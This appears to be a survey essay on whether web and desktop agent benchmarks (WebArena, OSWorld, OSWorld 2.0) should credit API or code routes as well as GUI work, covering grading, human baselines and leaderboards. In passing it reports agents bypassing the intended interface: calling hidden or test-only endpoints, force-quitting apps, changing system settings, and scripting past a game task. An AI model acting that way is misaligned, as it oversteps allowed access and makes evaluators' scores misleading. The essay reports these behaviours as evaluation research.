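# API calls versus GUI interaction as legitimate routes for web agents

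## How web and desktop agents act and how their work is scored

Web and desktop agents are programs that carry out computer tasks a person describes in ordinary language. In each agent, a language model receives a description of the current page or screen, chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats this until it declares the task finished or reaches its step limit. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a program that checks the outcome of each.

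An agent can act on many sites and applications in two ways. It can use the graphical user interface (GUI), which consists of the windows, pages, buttons and menus that a person sees and clicks. It can also bypass the GUI with code, often by calling an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that a program can send to a service to read or change its data. Researchers disagree about whether a benchmark should give work done through code the same credit as work done through the GUI.

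### One task, two routes

A task from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, shows how much browsing and calling APIs can differ. The agent has to find out how many commits (saved sets of changes to a project's files) the user SaptakS made to the project a11yproject. The project is on a copy of GitLab, a site where programmers store and collaborate on code. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to an agent that could only browse and to one that could only call APIs and run code.

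The browsing agent took five steps to open the site, log in, and click the project, "Repository" and then "Commits". Other users had made many commits, so those by SaptakS were far down the page, and the agent began to scroll. It had still not reached them at step 15, the last it was allowed, and it answered that SaptakS had made none.

The other agent needed three lines of Python. The first sends a request to an endpoint, an API address that performs one operation, in this case listing a GitLab project's commits. The second turns the reply into a list, and the third counts the entries whose author is SaptakS. The code can filter by author because the reply is structured data, with labelled fields for each commit's identifier, date, title, message and author. Song and colleagues warn in their agent's prompt that a reply may hold only the first few entries, but the script as printed sends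 a single request. If GitLab cut the list short, the agent would have to request the remaining pages or it would miscount too.

The browsing agent worked from the page's accessibility tree, a structured text list of the elements on the page with their names and roles. A button might appear as "[1582] Add to Cart", and the agent would press it by giving that number. The list is much shorter than the page's full source code, but Song and colleagues note that many language models are unfamiliar with the format and that agents using it struggle with content that loads late or is out of view.

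An action space is the set of actions that a benchmark or agent program lets the model take. A GUI-only agent can click, type, scroll and navigate, an API-only agent acts only through API calls and code, and a hybrid agent can switch between the two within one task. Song and colleagues built a hybrid agent that could message the user, run Python or take a browser action at each step. It solved 38.9% of WebArena's tasks, while their GUI-only agent solved 14.8%. All their agents used GPT-4o on the same tasks, so this is close to a matched comparison, in which the model, tasks and grader stay fixed and only the interface changes. On a desktop computer, the usual alternative to the GUI is the command line (CLI), a text interface for running commands and scripts directly on the machine.

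An API-only agent also needs to be told which endpoints exist. Song and colleagues looked up each site's official documentation by hand. Where a site had none, they searched its code for undocumented endpoints, which the site's own pages call but its owner has not published for outside use. They then had GPT-4o write documentation for them. A GUI-only agent needs no such preparation for a new site.

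### WebArena

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena* to behave like the real web while giving every agent the same conditions. They sorted about 200 examples from their own browsing histories into categories and built a working site for each of the four most prominent: an online shop, a discussion forum, a platform for software development, and the administration system behind an online store. They added a map, a copy of the English Wikipedia, user manuals, a calculator and a scratchpad. Everything runs on the tester's own machines because live sites change their content and block automated visitors, either of which would spoil a comparison between agents tested months apart.

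The sites run on open-source software filled with data sampled from real ones. The GitLab copy is built from GitLab's own code. The forum stands in for Reddit but runs on a different program, Postmill, and has fewer functions than Reddit. An agent that uses an API is therefore limited to the one the substitute software provides, which may be better or worse than the real site's API.

The benchmark has 812 tasks. The designers wrote 241 templates, sentences with blanks for details such as a site or a product, and filled in each about three times. They told annotators to avoid anything that one or two actions could accomplish. The actions they had in mind were those of a browser, and the commit count shows that a task can be long in clicks and short in code. Song and colleagues give the number of tasks on each site:

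| Site | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 187 | Change the delivery address of the most recent order |
| Shop administration | 182 | Count the reviews that mention the term "satisfied" |
| GitLab | 180 | Submit a merge request and assign a reviewer |
| Map | 109 | List the international airports within 50 km by road of a university |
| Forum | 106 | Count one user's comments that have more downvotes than upvotes |
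| Two sites together | 48 | Save the addresses of five recent forum posts in a GitLab file |

Zhou and colleagues check the work in three ways, depending on the task. For a question, the checker compares the agent's answer with a reference answer by requiring an exact match, looking for certain words, or asking GPT-4 whether the two mean the same. The commit count is a question of this kind, and the checker scores it from the number alone.

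For a task that changes something on the site, a small program finds the relevant content and checks it. One task, for example, asks the agent to post a question about whether you need a car in New York. The program opens the latest post, checks its URL to confirm that it is in the "nyc" forum, and looks for the words "a car in NYC" in the text. These programs find content through database queries, scripts run on the page, or calls to the site's API, whichever was easiest to write.

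For a navigation task, the checker looks at the URL of the agent's final page, so the check requires a browser. For example, if the task is to check out the merge requests assigned to the user, the agent succeeds if it ends on GitLab's list of merge requests filtered by that user's name.

Some tasks are deliberately impossible. In one, the agent is told to find a shop's telephone number, which is not on the shop's site, and it passes by answering that the task cannot be done.

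In the formal description, the environment has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations O and a transition function T, which gives the state that follows from taking an action in a given state. A reward function maps the sequence of actions and states to a score. The dispute over APIs is mostly about what A should include. Zhou and colleagues designed theirs to imitate the keyboard and mouse operations available on a web page: clicking, hovering, typing, pressing keys, scrolling, switching tabs, and going to an address. An agent can still take some shortcuts, such as guessing a page's address to skip the menus that lead to it. They chose to check results rather than compare an agent's actions with a reference sequence, because a complex task usually has several valid paths. Their design therefore gives some support to both sides, since its actions imitate those of a person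 using a browser but its checks leave the path largely open.

For a human baseline, five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates. Their success rate was 78.24%, compared with 14.41% for the best GPT-4 agent of 2023. They averaged 110 seconds a task. Half of their failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the task unfinished.

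### OSWorld and its revisions

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the same kind of test from the browser to the whole desktop. It sets 369 tasks on a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, with a further 43 on Windows for analysis. The applications are the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail program, the VLC media player, the VS Code editor, the GIMP image editor, LibreOffice's word processor, spreadsheet and slide programs, and basic tools such as the file manager and the terminal. Of the 369 tasks, 268 involve a single application and 101 need several. Thirty of the 369 tasks are infeasible, and the agent earns its point on these by recognising that they can't be done.

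The tasks come from forums, tutorials, video courses and earlier benchmarks, and many begin partway through a piece of work, with a file already open. In a typical task, the agent must delete all the cookies that Amazon has saved in the browser. In another, it must rename a sheet in a spreadsheet, copy it, and place the copy before a second sheet.

In OSWorld, the agent sees a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. It acts by writing Python code for pyautogui, a package that controls the mouse and keyboard. A single action might be a click at the point 300 pixels across and 540 down. Three special actions let the agent wait, declare the task done, or declare it infeasible. A basic agent writes Python at every step but still counts as GUI-only, because its code does only what a person could do with the mouse and keyboard.

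That agent can also use the command line. Xie and colleagues give Ctrl+Alt+T as an example of a key combination it can press, which on a standard Ubuntu desktop opens a terminal window where the agent can type any command. They describe their tasks as involving both graphical and command-line interfaces, so terminal work was part of the design. A hybrid agent can run code directly as an action, without first opening a terminal window and typing into it.

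OSWorld uses final-state grading, which scores a task by the state of the computer at the end, regardless of the steps taken. When the agent stops, the grading program may save open files or bring a window to the front. It then collects the relevant data and runs a test written for that task. For the Amazon request, it checks the browser's stored cookies for any from amazon.com. For the spreadsheet, it compares the finished file with a reference copy. The benchmark has 134 such evaluation functions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes in its review that OSWorld doesn't penalize a model for reaching the target state through unexpected or unintended actions.

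The human baseline on OSWorld is 72.36%. The testers were computer science students with basic computer skills who had not seen the tasks or the software before, and their median time was about 112 seconds. Practised users of GIMP or LibreOffice would presumably do better. On 100 WebArena tasks in the same set-up, people reached 88%, about ten points higher than Zhou and colleagues had measured with their own testers.

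Comparing OSWorld scores requires some care because the benchmark changed in July 2025. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong research group that made it, replaced the original with a corrected edition, described in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Over the preceding 15 months, AI companies and other users had reported about 300 problems. Websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, instructions were ambiguous, and graders rejected correct work.

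Several of the repairs concern the route an agent takes. The designers had marked a request for a custom background in VS Code as infeasible, but models then found that an extension could do it. XLANG Lab responded to cases like this by accepting more solutions. In other tasks, it ruled out routes by adding phrases such as "using only built-in features" to the instruction, or by banning the agent there from launching a separate web browser. A benchmark that grades by final state can therefore still restrict the method, as long as the restriction is in the instruction.

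XLANG Lab writes that the revision mainly changed the graders and edited the instructions only where necessary, but Epoch AI reports that it affected most of the instructions and that later edits changed about another 10%. The human score of about 72% comes from the original study, so it reflects performance on the uncorrected tasks.

The number of tasks also varies. Eight of the 369 depend on Google Drive and often fail to start because of network problems, and XLANG Lab says on its *OSWorld* site that testers may leave them out. Many published results therefore cover only 361 tasks.

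By mid-2026 the best agents had passed the human baseline. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified. The paper introduces a successor benchmark, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released that June. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original, and the grader checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The best agent in the paper fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Because this is a separate benchmark, its scores should not be read as a continuation of the earlier results.

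### The question in dispute

The same benchmark can include results from agents with quite different action spaces. The main official baselines on OSWorld 2.0 typically use only GUI actions, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a program for running agents on long tasks, adds a component that executes shell commands on the same virtual machine. The same evaluator scores both. Some newer benchmarks avoid this ambiguity by designing tasks that combine several kinds of action. WeaveBench, listed in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), has 114 tasks that combine GUI, command line, code and browser, and its judge inspects the record of actions along with the resulting files.

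Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a scoring rule in a way that defeats its designer's purpose. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route but whose grader checks only the waypoints. An agent could earn credit there with a driving route, without using an API or code.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score measures the ability people take it to measure. Epoch AI judges that almost half of OSWorld's tasks need little or no GUI work, so agents can earn much of their score by other means. This makes the score less valid as a measure of skill with windows and menus, but not as a measure of the ability to get things done on a computer.

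Views differ on whether a benchmark such as WebArena or OSWorld should count a task as solved when the agent used an API or code instead of the graphical interface. One view is that it should, because the person who set the task asked for a result and any permitted route to it will do. Another is that it should not, because these benchmarks exist to measure whether an agent can operate the interfaces people use. A third is that both routes should count, but every result should state which interface the agent had, and rankings should compare only agents that had the same one.

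## The case for accepting any route that completes the task

A person who asks how many commits SaptakS made to a project wants the right number, and three lines of Python supply it as well as any amount of scrolling would. The case for accepting any route generalises from examples like this. It rests on three premises:

- The user wants the result and has no stake in how the agent reaches it.
- WebArena and OSWorld already grade mostly by results, so their designers have in effect agreed.
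- An agent in real use can call APIs and run code wherever these are available, so a test that forbids them imposes a handicap the agent would not otherwise have.

If all this is right, a benchmark should give the same credit for a finished task whether the agent clicked or wrote code. But most researchers on this side write about how to build agents and say little about how to score them. Their evidence about the handicap is stronger than their evidence about what a benchmark is for.

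### Interfaces for people and interfaces for machines

Song and colleagues start from the idea that designers build web pages for people and APIs for programs. They listed the results of their API-only and hybrid agents beside those of browsing agents, so in practice they scored both routes alike. Three of the paper's four authors had also helped create WebArena, so at least some of the benchmark's creators did not regard an API call as cheating.

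They conclude that APIs are often preferable to the GUI, or at least a useful addition to it. Later work goes further. *Webwright* (Lu, Xu and colleagues) argues that predicting one click at a time made sense when models were poor at writing and debugging code, but holds them back now that they are good at both. Its agent has only a terminal, from which it launches browsers and controls them with scripts. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to desktop and design software, and concludes that digital environments are "far more programmable than their GUI interfaces imply".

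*CLI-Anything* (2026), which gives desktop programs a command-line interface, relies on a similar observation, that professional software already contains file formats, command systems and APIs beneath its windows. It proposes to open these layers to agents while keeping the GUI for people and as a fallback. The other projects also keep clicking as a fallback. Webwright concedes that clicking, typing and scrolling are more general, because they work everywhere a person can work.

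Even if pages suit people better than models, it doesn't follow that agents should use today's APIs. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* also argues that human interfaces suit models poorly, but it counts bypassing them through APIs among the methods that struggle. It calls for a new kind of interface designed for agents.

### Web Verbs

Jiang, Xi and colleagues at Microsoft Research and two universities describe one such interface in *Position*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. In the summary on Microsoft's site, they call clicks and keystrokes "brittle, inefficient, and difficult to verify". The meaning of a click depends on the page around it, a long task needs dozens of clicks, and a list of them is poor evidence of what the agent was trying to do. But they do not think existing APIs are enough. A travel site may let programs search for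 flights through an API but require them to use its web pages to choose a seat or claim a refund.

Jiang and colleagues propose web verbs, functions that each perform one operation on a website, such as adding an item to a cart. A verb's definition describes the operation in plain language, names each input and its type, and gives the structure of the output. They call these verbs "typed actions" because a program can check that it is passing the right kind of data.

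Their example is get_direction, a verb for Google Maps that takes a starting point and a destination and returns the travel time, distance and route. It runs a script written with Playwright, a library for controlling a browser with code. The script opens the directions page, fills in the two boxes, clicks "Driving" and reads the results from the page. A developer could replace the script with an API call without changing how agents use the verb.

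In one test, an agent received a request from a traveller who was spending three days in Anchorage and visiting two museums a day. The traveller wanted hotels ranked by their total distance from all the chosen museums. The agent used one API function to find museums and hotels, then wrote a short program that called get_direction for every hotel and museum pair and added up the distances for each hotel. An agent that worked through the browser instead entered the museums as successive stops on a single route and used the length of that route. Its clicks all worked, but the length of a route through the museums is not the sum of a hotel's distances to each one. A browser agent could use the correct method, but it would need 30 searches to compare five hotels and six museums.

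Ideally, each site's owner would publish its verbs, since owners know their sites and can keep the verbs working when the sites change. Until then, outside developers and volunteers could write verbs that run through the browser, much as they write browser extensions, and an owner could later replace a popular one with an official version. Each web domain would control its own names, as in amazon.com::addToCart. Owners would also give important page elements labels that they promise not to change, so that a redesign would not break the verbs.

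An agent would search a library of verbs for those that fit its task and write a program that calls them. If a verb failed, it would return a description of the failure, and the agent could try another verb or fall back on clicking. Each call would leave a record of its inputs and outputs. Verbs could also include software-checkable conditions that must hold before or after they run.

The evidence for the proposal is limited so far. Jiang and colleagues wrote verbs for more than ten sites and report that all of their 100 or more test tasks succeeded, but they describe a browser agent's attempts at only two of them. They also cite CUGA, an IBM browser agent, as a sign that clicking becomes less reliable over long tasks. CUGA solved 61.7% of WebArena overall but 35.4% of the tasks that span several sites. Song and colleagues' API-only agent also did worse on those tasks, falling from 29.2%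 overall to 8.3%, so clicking can't fully explain the drop.

Verbs also make it harder to define bypassing the GUI. The script inside get_direction clicks the same buttons a person would, but the agent makes a single function call. Anyone designing a benchmark that allowed only GUI actions would have to decide whether that call counts as one.

### API and GUI agents compared

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of agent on nine dimensions. The table covers the dimensions most relevant to the choice of route and combines availability and flexibility into one category, coverage.

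| Dimension | API agent | GUI agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Predictable when endpoints are stable | Errors add up over many steps, and layouts change | API |
| Speed | Can finish a complex task in one call | Needs a series of clicks and keystrokes | API |
| Coverage | Only the functions developers have exposed | Anything visible on the screen | GUI |
| Security | Owners can set permissions and limits for each endpoint | May reach controls that delete data or need special privileges | API |
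| Maintenance | Keeps working while the API's version is stable | Can break when a page is redesigned | API |
| Transparency | Works in the background, so users mostly see the outcome | Users can watch each step and intervene | GUI |

Zhang and colleagues recommend API agents where stable, documented endpoints exist. They favour GUI agents for old or closed software, for checking how something looks, and for graphical work such as drawing. Where an API covers only part of a job, they suggest a hybrid. They based these recommendations on the design of each kind of agent and ran no experiments, but later tests are relevant to several rows of the table.

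There is good evidence that agents work faster without a GUI. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested agents on 343 tasks in 14 applications, all suitable for either route. Claude Code, a coding agent that works from the command line, took an average of 141 seconds per task, while two GUI agents took 288 and 622. However, the GUI agents passed more tasks, with success rates of 75.2% and 73.0%. The agents differed in more than their interface, so this result doesn't prove that clicking is more reliable, but it is a reason not to assume that the command line is.

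A closer comparison comes from ServiceNow, whose software manages IT requests and other office work. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave the same model either a browser or a terminal from which it could call the platform's API, and tested both on 729 tasks across ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext, a business management system. For three of the four models, the two success rates were within about a point of each other. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the browser agent solved 79.9% at $3.97 a task and the terminal agent 78.7% at $1.22. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with which the terminal agent solved 77.5% and the browser agent 68.9%. The browser agent could also run JavaScript on the page, so it was not strictly GUI-only. On these fairly short tasks, then, working without the API mostly raised the cost rather than lowering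 the success rate.

On longer tasks the handicap looks much larger. Odysseys is a set of 200 browsing tasks that each take many steps across several sites. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 completed 33.5% of them by clicking and 77.5% with CUAWright, which controlled the browser through code. But CUAWright also gives the model a folder for notes and scripts. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed 27.6% of tasks with the folder and 15.5% without it, while the official GUI baseline for that model was 27.3%. A gain over a clicking agent can therefore come from saved notes and scripts as well as from a better interface.

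Bechard and colleagues confirm the GUI's advantage in coverage. ServiceNow, for example, lets an administrator temporarily act as another user. The terminal agent found what looked like the right endpoint and received a reply indicating success, but nothing changed because the feature depends on cookies stored in the browser. The browser agent needed two clicks. Only ten of the 330 ServiceNow tasks were of this kind, but a site without a usable API would raise the same problem for every task.

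The security advantage applies to fewer agents than the table suggests, because Zhang and colleagues define an API agent as one that chooses from a fixed list of functions. The agents in *Beyond Browsing* and *Terminal Agents Suffice* write their own code, and an agent with a terminal can do anything its account allows. A fixed list would limit the possible damage but remove much of the flexibility that makes these agents effective. When Bechard and colleagues gave agents ready-made lists of tools instead of a terminal, overall success fell to between 33% and 39%.

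Zhang and colleagues consider the GUI more transparent, while Jiang and colleagues call clicks hard to verify. They have different observers in mind. Someone watching the screen can follow clicks and step in before a mistake, but a reviewer checking the work afterwards would probably prefer a short program with its inputs and outputs to a recording of 80 clicks.

### From what users want to what benchmarks measure

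The argument is weakest when applied to benchmarks. A user who wants a particular task done on a particular site may reasonably ignore the route, but people who read benchmark scores want to predict how an agent will do on other tasks, including some on sites without an API. A score achieved through GitLab's API is little evidence of how well the agent would do where it had to click.

Automatic grading probably makes this worse. *CLI-Anything* points out that when code can check a piece of work, code can often produce it. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can check, so their benchmarks are likely to have a larger share of tasks that suit code than ordinary computer work does.

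The argument from final-state grading is also weaker than it looks, because a benchmark can grade the final state and still restrict the method, as OSWorld-Verified does in some tasks. In *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), the researchers graded the application's final state but barred GUI agents from running code, using a shell or editing files directly. That restriction was sensible for their purpose, which was to measure the effect of the interface separately from programming skill.

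Users do care about the route if it costs more or leaves unwanted changes behind. Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that their graders check that the requested change was made, but not whether anything else changed. They reviewed every request that altered data and found that unintended changes were rare for both kinds of agent. Even Jiang and colleagues want future benchmarks to check whether an agent respected the site's policies as well as whether it reached the right answer.

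The best reply is that banning code makes the prediction worse. People who deploy agents can give them a terminal as well as a browser, so a score earned without the terminal describes an agent that few of them would choose to run. If readers want to know how agents cope without an API, the benchmark should include more sites that lack one, where agents would have to click and the score would reflect how well they did it. Bechard and colleagues add that they adapted most of the tasks in their own comparison from WebArena and WorkArena, which researchers had built to test web agents, so they did not start from tasks chosen to favor code.

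This is a good reply for a benchmark meant to measure whether agents get work done, provided that the mix of sites resembles what users face and agents have only the access they would have in use. WebArena may not meet the second condition. Its forum began with 18 endpoints, and Song and colleagues wrote another 13 to imitate the real Reddit, but an agent working for an ordinary user can't add endpoints to someone else's site. Supplying new endpoints can therefore give an agent an advantage it would not have when deployed, even if forbidding code may impose an equally unrealistic handicap.

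## The case for requiring the graphical interface

On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned almost the same average score, about 49% of the available points. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, API requests or file edits in 77 of the 108 tasks. Opus 4.7 did so in 15, and otherwise mostly worked through the visible interface or combined the two approaches. These counts are approximate, because GPT-5.5 classified the runs by main method (with human checks) and there was only one run per model. Still, the similar scores don't show that the models are equally skilled at operating software by sight, since GPT-5.5 seldom depended on that skill.

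The main argument for requiring the GUI is about construct validity. If people take a score to mean that an agent can navigate unfamiliar windows and menus, an agent that edits the file directly with a script earns points without showing that it can. The argument assumes only that people read the score as a measure of GUI skill, not that scripts are cheating or that users care how the work gets done.

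One of the benchmark's tasks uses Chrome's built-in dinosaur game, in which the player has to react to obstacles as they approach. The task tests whether an agent that sees the screen only in occasional screenshots can still act in time. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by injecting a script into the page that read the game's pixels and generated the inputs. This was good programming, but it doesn't show whether the model could have played from screenshots. In their analysis of what agents find difficult, the designers label the challenge "Untested" for this run, though the pass still counts in the benchmark's raw scores.

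### OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam

OSWorld 2.0 makes GUI-based operation "the central object of evaluation". It contrasts this approach with *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional work built from projects that specialists had already completed in their own jobs. That benchmark has 1,490 tasks, 150 of them public, in 55 fields, and it treats the GUI as one tool alongside the terminal, file editing and API calls. Only 34% of the public tasks name graphical software as the primary tool.

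Sun and colleagues gave every agent in their main comparison 14 tools for operating the desktop, but most agents made little use of them and did graphical tasks with scripts instead. This doesn't invalidate the scores, because the benchmark grades the finished product, and Sun and colleagues call the common habit of equating computer-use agents with GUI agents "incomplete". But they still describe GUI use as below what the tasks demand. They suggest that in the failed runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 that they examined, the agent lacked specialist knowledge and so improvised scripts instead of using the software an expert would have chosen.

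OSWorld 2.0 has more tasks that are hard to do without looking at the screen. Of its 108 tasks, 45 require precise positioning or visual comparison, 30 involve editing images, video, audio or 3D models, and six take place on screens that change between the agent's screenshot and its next action. The software includes FreeCAD for mechanical design, Shotcut for video editing, MuseScore for music notation, and 31 websites hosted by the testers, many of which imitate real services such as email, online banking and visa applications. About 65% of the tasks need at least two applications or services.

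In one task, the agent must claim travel expenses for a conference and a talk. It has to read the reimbursement policy, find the receipts in an email inbox, match them to bank charges, and look up the claimant's employee number in an earlier claim. It then fills in the form and uploads the evidence. One recorded run took 493 steps across five applications. The benchmark's median human time of about 1.6 hours is based on time ranges that two annotators gave for each task.

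Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of tasks, the best result at launch. Its partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed, was 54.8%. GPT-5.5 fully completed only 13.0% of tasks but had a partial score of 49.5%. Epoch AI charts full completion, which is harsher because one missed checkpoint fails the task.

Partial scores have since risen quickly. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), last updated on 3 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 70.6%. The comparable figure at launch is 54.8%, not 20.6%. These scores need some caution because Yutori makes an agent in the same ranking, and it added results from other sources because the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June. The table records reasoning effort and whether a model could send several actions at once, but not how much of the work went through a terminal.

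### What the rules allow

Despite its stated aim, OSWorld 2.0 does not confine agents to windows and menus. In the official baselines, the models see only screenshots and have up to 500 steps. Claude models act through Anthropic's computer-use tool, and the others use pyautogui, as in the original OSWorld. None has a separate tool for running shell commands, but they can still type them into a terminal window.

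Terminal commands made up 24.7% of the agents' actions, nearly as many as mouse clicks at 27.4%. In the expenses run, the agent wrote a Python script in the terminal to assemble three of the documents it had to upload. The designers present that run as representative of the long workflows they wanted to test. So although the baselines are limited to GUI input devices, they do much of their work in the terminal.

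The designers are stricter about some other shortcuts. In their safety analysis, they count bypassing the visible interface as unsafe behaviour and find it in about a third of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. That category includes force-quitting applications and changing system settings, which are objectionable for reasons unrelated to the GUI, but it also includes calling a site's hidden APIs, which they recorded in nine runs. They audited the graders for loopholes of this sort too, though they did not forbid code in general.

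A benchmark that really required the GUI would need a stricter rule, like the one in *GUI vs. CLI*. Even that rule leaves some awkward cases, since a spreadsheet formula is a small program and FreeCAD has a Python console inside its own window. A workable rule might allow formulas and shortcuts that ordinary users type and exclude consoles and macros, but someone would have to decide what counts as which in each application.

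### Software with no other way in

The second argument is that an agent that can use graphical interfaces can handle more sites. Learning to use one program through its interface helps a person use the next, and the same should hold for an agent. A script written for one site's API doesn't help with other sites in this way. Some tasks also offer no alternative to the interface. People applying for a visa or filing an insurance claim often have only a web form, so an agent acting for them has to fill it in.

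A benchmark site can have API endpoints that ordinary users of the real site don't have, because testers need them to run the test. Each site built on OSWorld 2.0's common web framework has endpoints that testers use to load the starting data and read the final state. The agent is supposed to use only the pages. If it found those endpoints and wrote to them, its success would be weak evidence that it could do the task on the real site, because the endpoints exist only for testing.

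It is harder to say how much software offers only a GUI. The 34% in *Agents' Last Exam* is the share of tasks whose main tool is graphical, but many graphical programs can also be scripted, such as FreeCAD and Blender, which both accept Python, so the figure doesn't measure how much software is GUI-only. The coverage argument is therefore strongest for closed business systems and public web forms. It is weaker for open-source desktop software, which makes up much of both versions of OSWorld because testers can install it freely.

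The application can matter even when a script can edit the file directly. One OSWorld 2.0 task asks for an animated presentation that follows a video tutorial. GPT-5.5 identified the right effects but lost credit because it produced a series of rendered images instead of the editable objects the tutorial called for. In another task, it edited a workbook's internal XML and overwrote a protected row when it should have added approved purchases below it. These cases support the view that knowing the software is part of the job. They also suggest that a benchmark can reward this knowledge without banning code, by checking that a colleague could open the result and continue working on it.

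### What it means to beat the human baseline

The third argument is that allowing scripts can make comparisons with people misleading. When Xie and colleagues introduced the original OSWorld, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, against a human baseline of about 72%. They attributed the models' poor results mainly to weak GUI grounding (locating the right element on the screen) and limited operational knowledge (knowing how the software works). Readers who remember that explanation will naturally take a score above 72% to mean that models have overcome both weaknesses, but a model that reached it partly by running scripts may still be poor at finding buttons.

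The student testers were new to the software, and work that a script avoids, such as searching through menus for an unfamiliar command, slowed them down. A model that edits the spreadsheet file with Python has produced the right result more often than they did, but it has not beaten them at learning to use a spreadsheet program. A fair comparison of scripting ability would need human testers who can program and have the documentation.

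Requiring the GUI would make the comparison with the students cleaner but not perfect, because their desktop included a terminal and they may have typed commands too. OSWorld 2.0 mostly avoids this problem because its main human reference is how long the tasks take people, not how often people succeed. That time indicates the length of the tasks but gives no threshold for a model to pass.

### Whether operating a GUI is an obsolete skill

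One objection to a GUI-only rule is that it tests a skill agents no longer need, now that they can write code and use a terminal, much like testing accountants on arithmetic without a calculator.

Even Webwright and *CLI-Anything* retain clicking as a fallback. An agent needs that fallback when there is no API or its script has failed, and its overall reliability depends most on clicking in those cases. A score that combines the API and GUI routes can rise for years without showing whether the fallback has improved.

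Agents that were free to write code still had trouble with tasks that people found easy. OSWorld 2.0 compared expected human time with the average partial score of five models. Among the tasks that should take a person less than 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for the models and 44.4% were hard, though these percentages are rough because the group contains at most 25 tasks. The trouble was concentrated in work that depends on watching the screen. In a hotel booking task, for example, people can easily deal with a pop-up that keeps moving, but by the time the agent clicks on the close button, the pop-up has moved.

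Sun and colleagues provide a little more evidence from 105 Linux tasks, chosen because an agent can attempt them without seeing the desktop. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, Claude Code with GUI tools passed 16.7% of the tasks, while three terminal-only agent programs passed between 11.9% and 13.3%. The programs differ in other ways, so the GUI tools may not explain the gap. If they do, seeing the screen helps even when a terminal could be enough.

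A more serious difficulty for the GUI side is that removing code doesn't isolate GUI skill. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents failed mostly because they lost track of instructions, missed new information, guessed instead of asking, and didn't check the result. It states that basic GUI control was not the main problem. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* similarly reports that, in 122 genuine failures on five benchmarks, errors of planning and verification outnumbered errors in carrying out actions or finding the right control. An agent could therefore score badly on a strict GUI-only test even if it clicked accurately throughout.

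Researchers can measure a narrower skill with tests such as ScreenSpot-Pro, in which a model locates a control in a screenshot of professional software. But *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* points out that these tests leave out the difficulty of long GUI tasks, which is keeping track of the goal while the document changes over many actions. A GUI-only benchmark of whole tasks measures something between clicking ability and general competence, which is still useful for predicting how agents will perform on software they can reach only through the GUI.

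### Evidence that could change minds

The two sides disagree partly about a prediction that researchers could test. They could score a range of agents twice on the same tasks, once with code allowed and once with only the GUI, and then try all of them on unfamiliar software that has no usable API. If the scores with code allowed predicted those results as well as the GUI-only scores did, the restriction would add little, and supporters of a GUI requirement should be willing to drop it. If the GUI-only scores predicted the results much better, people who favor allowing any route would have to accept that their benchmark is less informative for users of closed software than it appears.

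A second useful test would sample the jobs people want agents to do and count how many can be finished with the APIs and permissions an ordinary user has. A very high share would support the claim that GUI skill is becoming obsolete. A low share would mean that current benchmarks make scripts look more widely useful than they are, because they use open-source programs and accessible files.

Existing comparisons do not answer either question. Bechard and colleagues found mostly similar results for browser and terminal agents, but they tested them on platforms where an API was available for nearly everything. Their results therefore do not show that either type of agent would score as well on a site without an API.

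## The case for declaring the interface and ranking by it

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed a best verified result of 90.2% on 7 August 2026, from an agent that could run code as an action. The best result from a model without that option was 86.0%. The lower figure is more useful to a company that needs an agent for a billing system with no API, and the higher one to a company that plans to give its agent a terminal. Supporters of the third view would accept both results but rank them separately.

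Those who want agents' interfaces declared and ranked separately argue that a score depends on the model, the program that runs the model, and the actions that program allows, so a reader who sees only the score can't tell which of these produced it. Epoch AI makes this complaint about OSWorld, where a difference between two scores could come from skill with the GUI, skill with a terminal and Python, or edits to the tasks.

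Labels help only if they are accurate and cover the differences that matter. Benchmarks vary a good deal in how much they record.

### What the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard records

XLANG Lab set up the verified leaderboard because scores from different groups had stopped being comparable. People ran the benchmark in their own environments, and some changed the tasks to get higher scores. To have a result verified, developers arrange for the maintainers to run their agent. They must upload the code that connects their model to OSWorld, allow the maintainers to publish it, and supply a report explaining how the agent works. They may keep the model itself behind a private API.

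Institutions the maintainers trust can instead send their own monitoring data and action records, so "verified" can mean that the maintainers ran the agent or that they accepted someone else's records. Xie and colleagues publish the action records of all verified runs, so outsiders can check how an agent did a particular task.

The leaderboard divides entries into three approach types. General models can operate a computer when prompted, but they can also hold a conversation or write programs. Developers train specialized models specifically for computer use. Agentic frameworks combine one or more models in a workflow, often with one model planning and another finding the controls to click.

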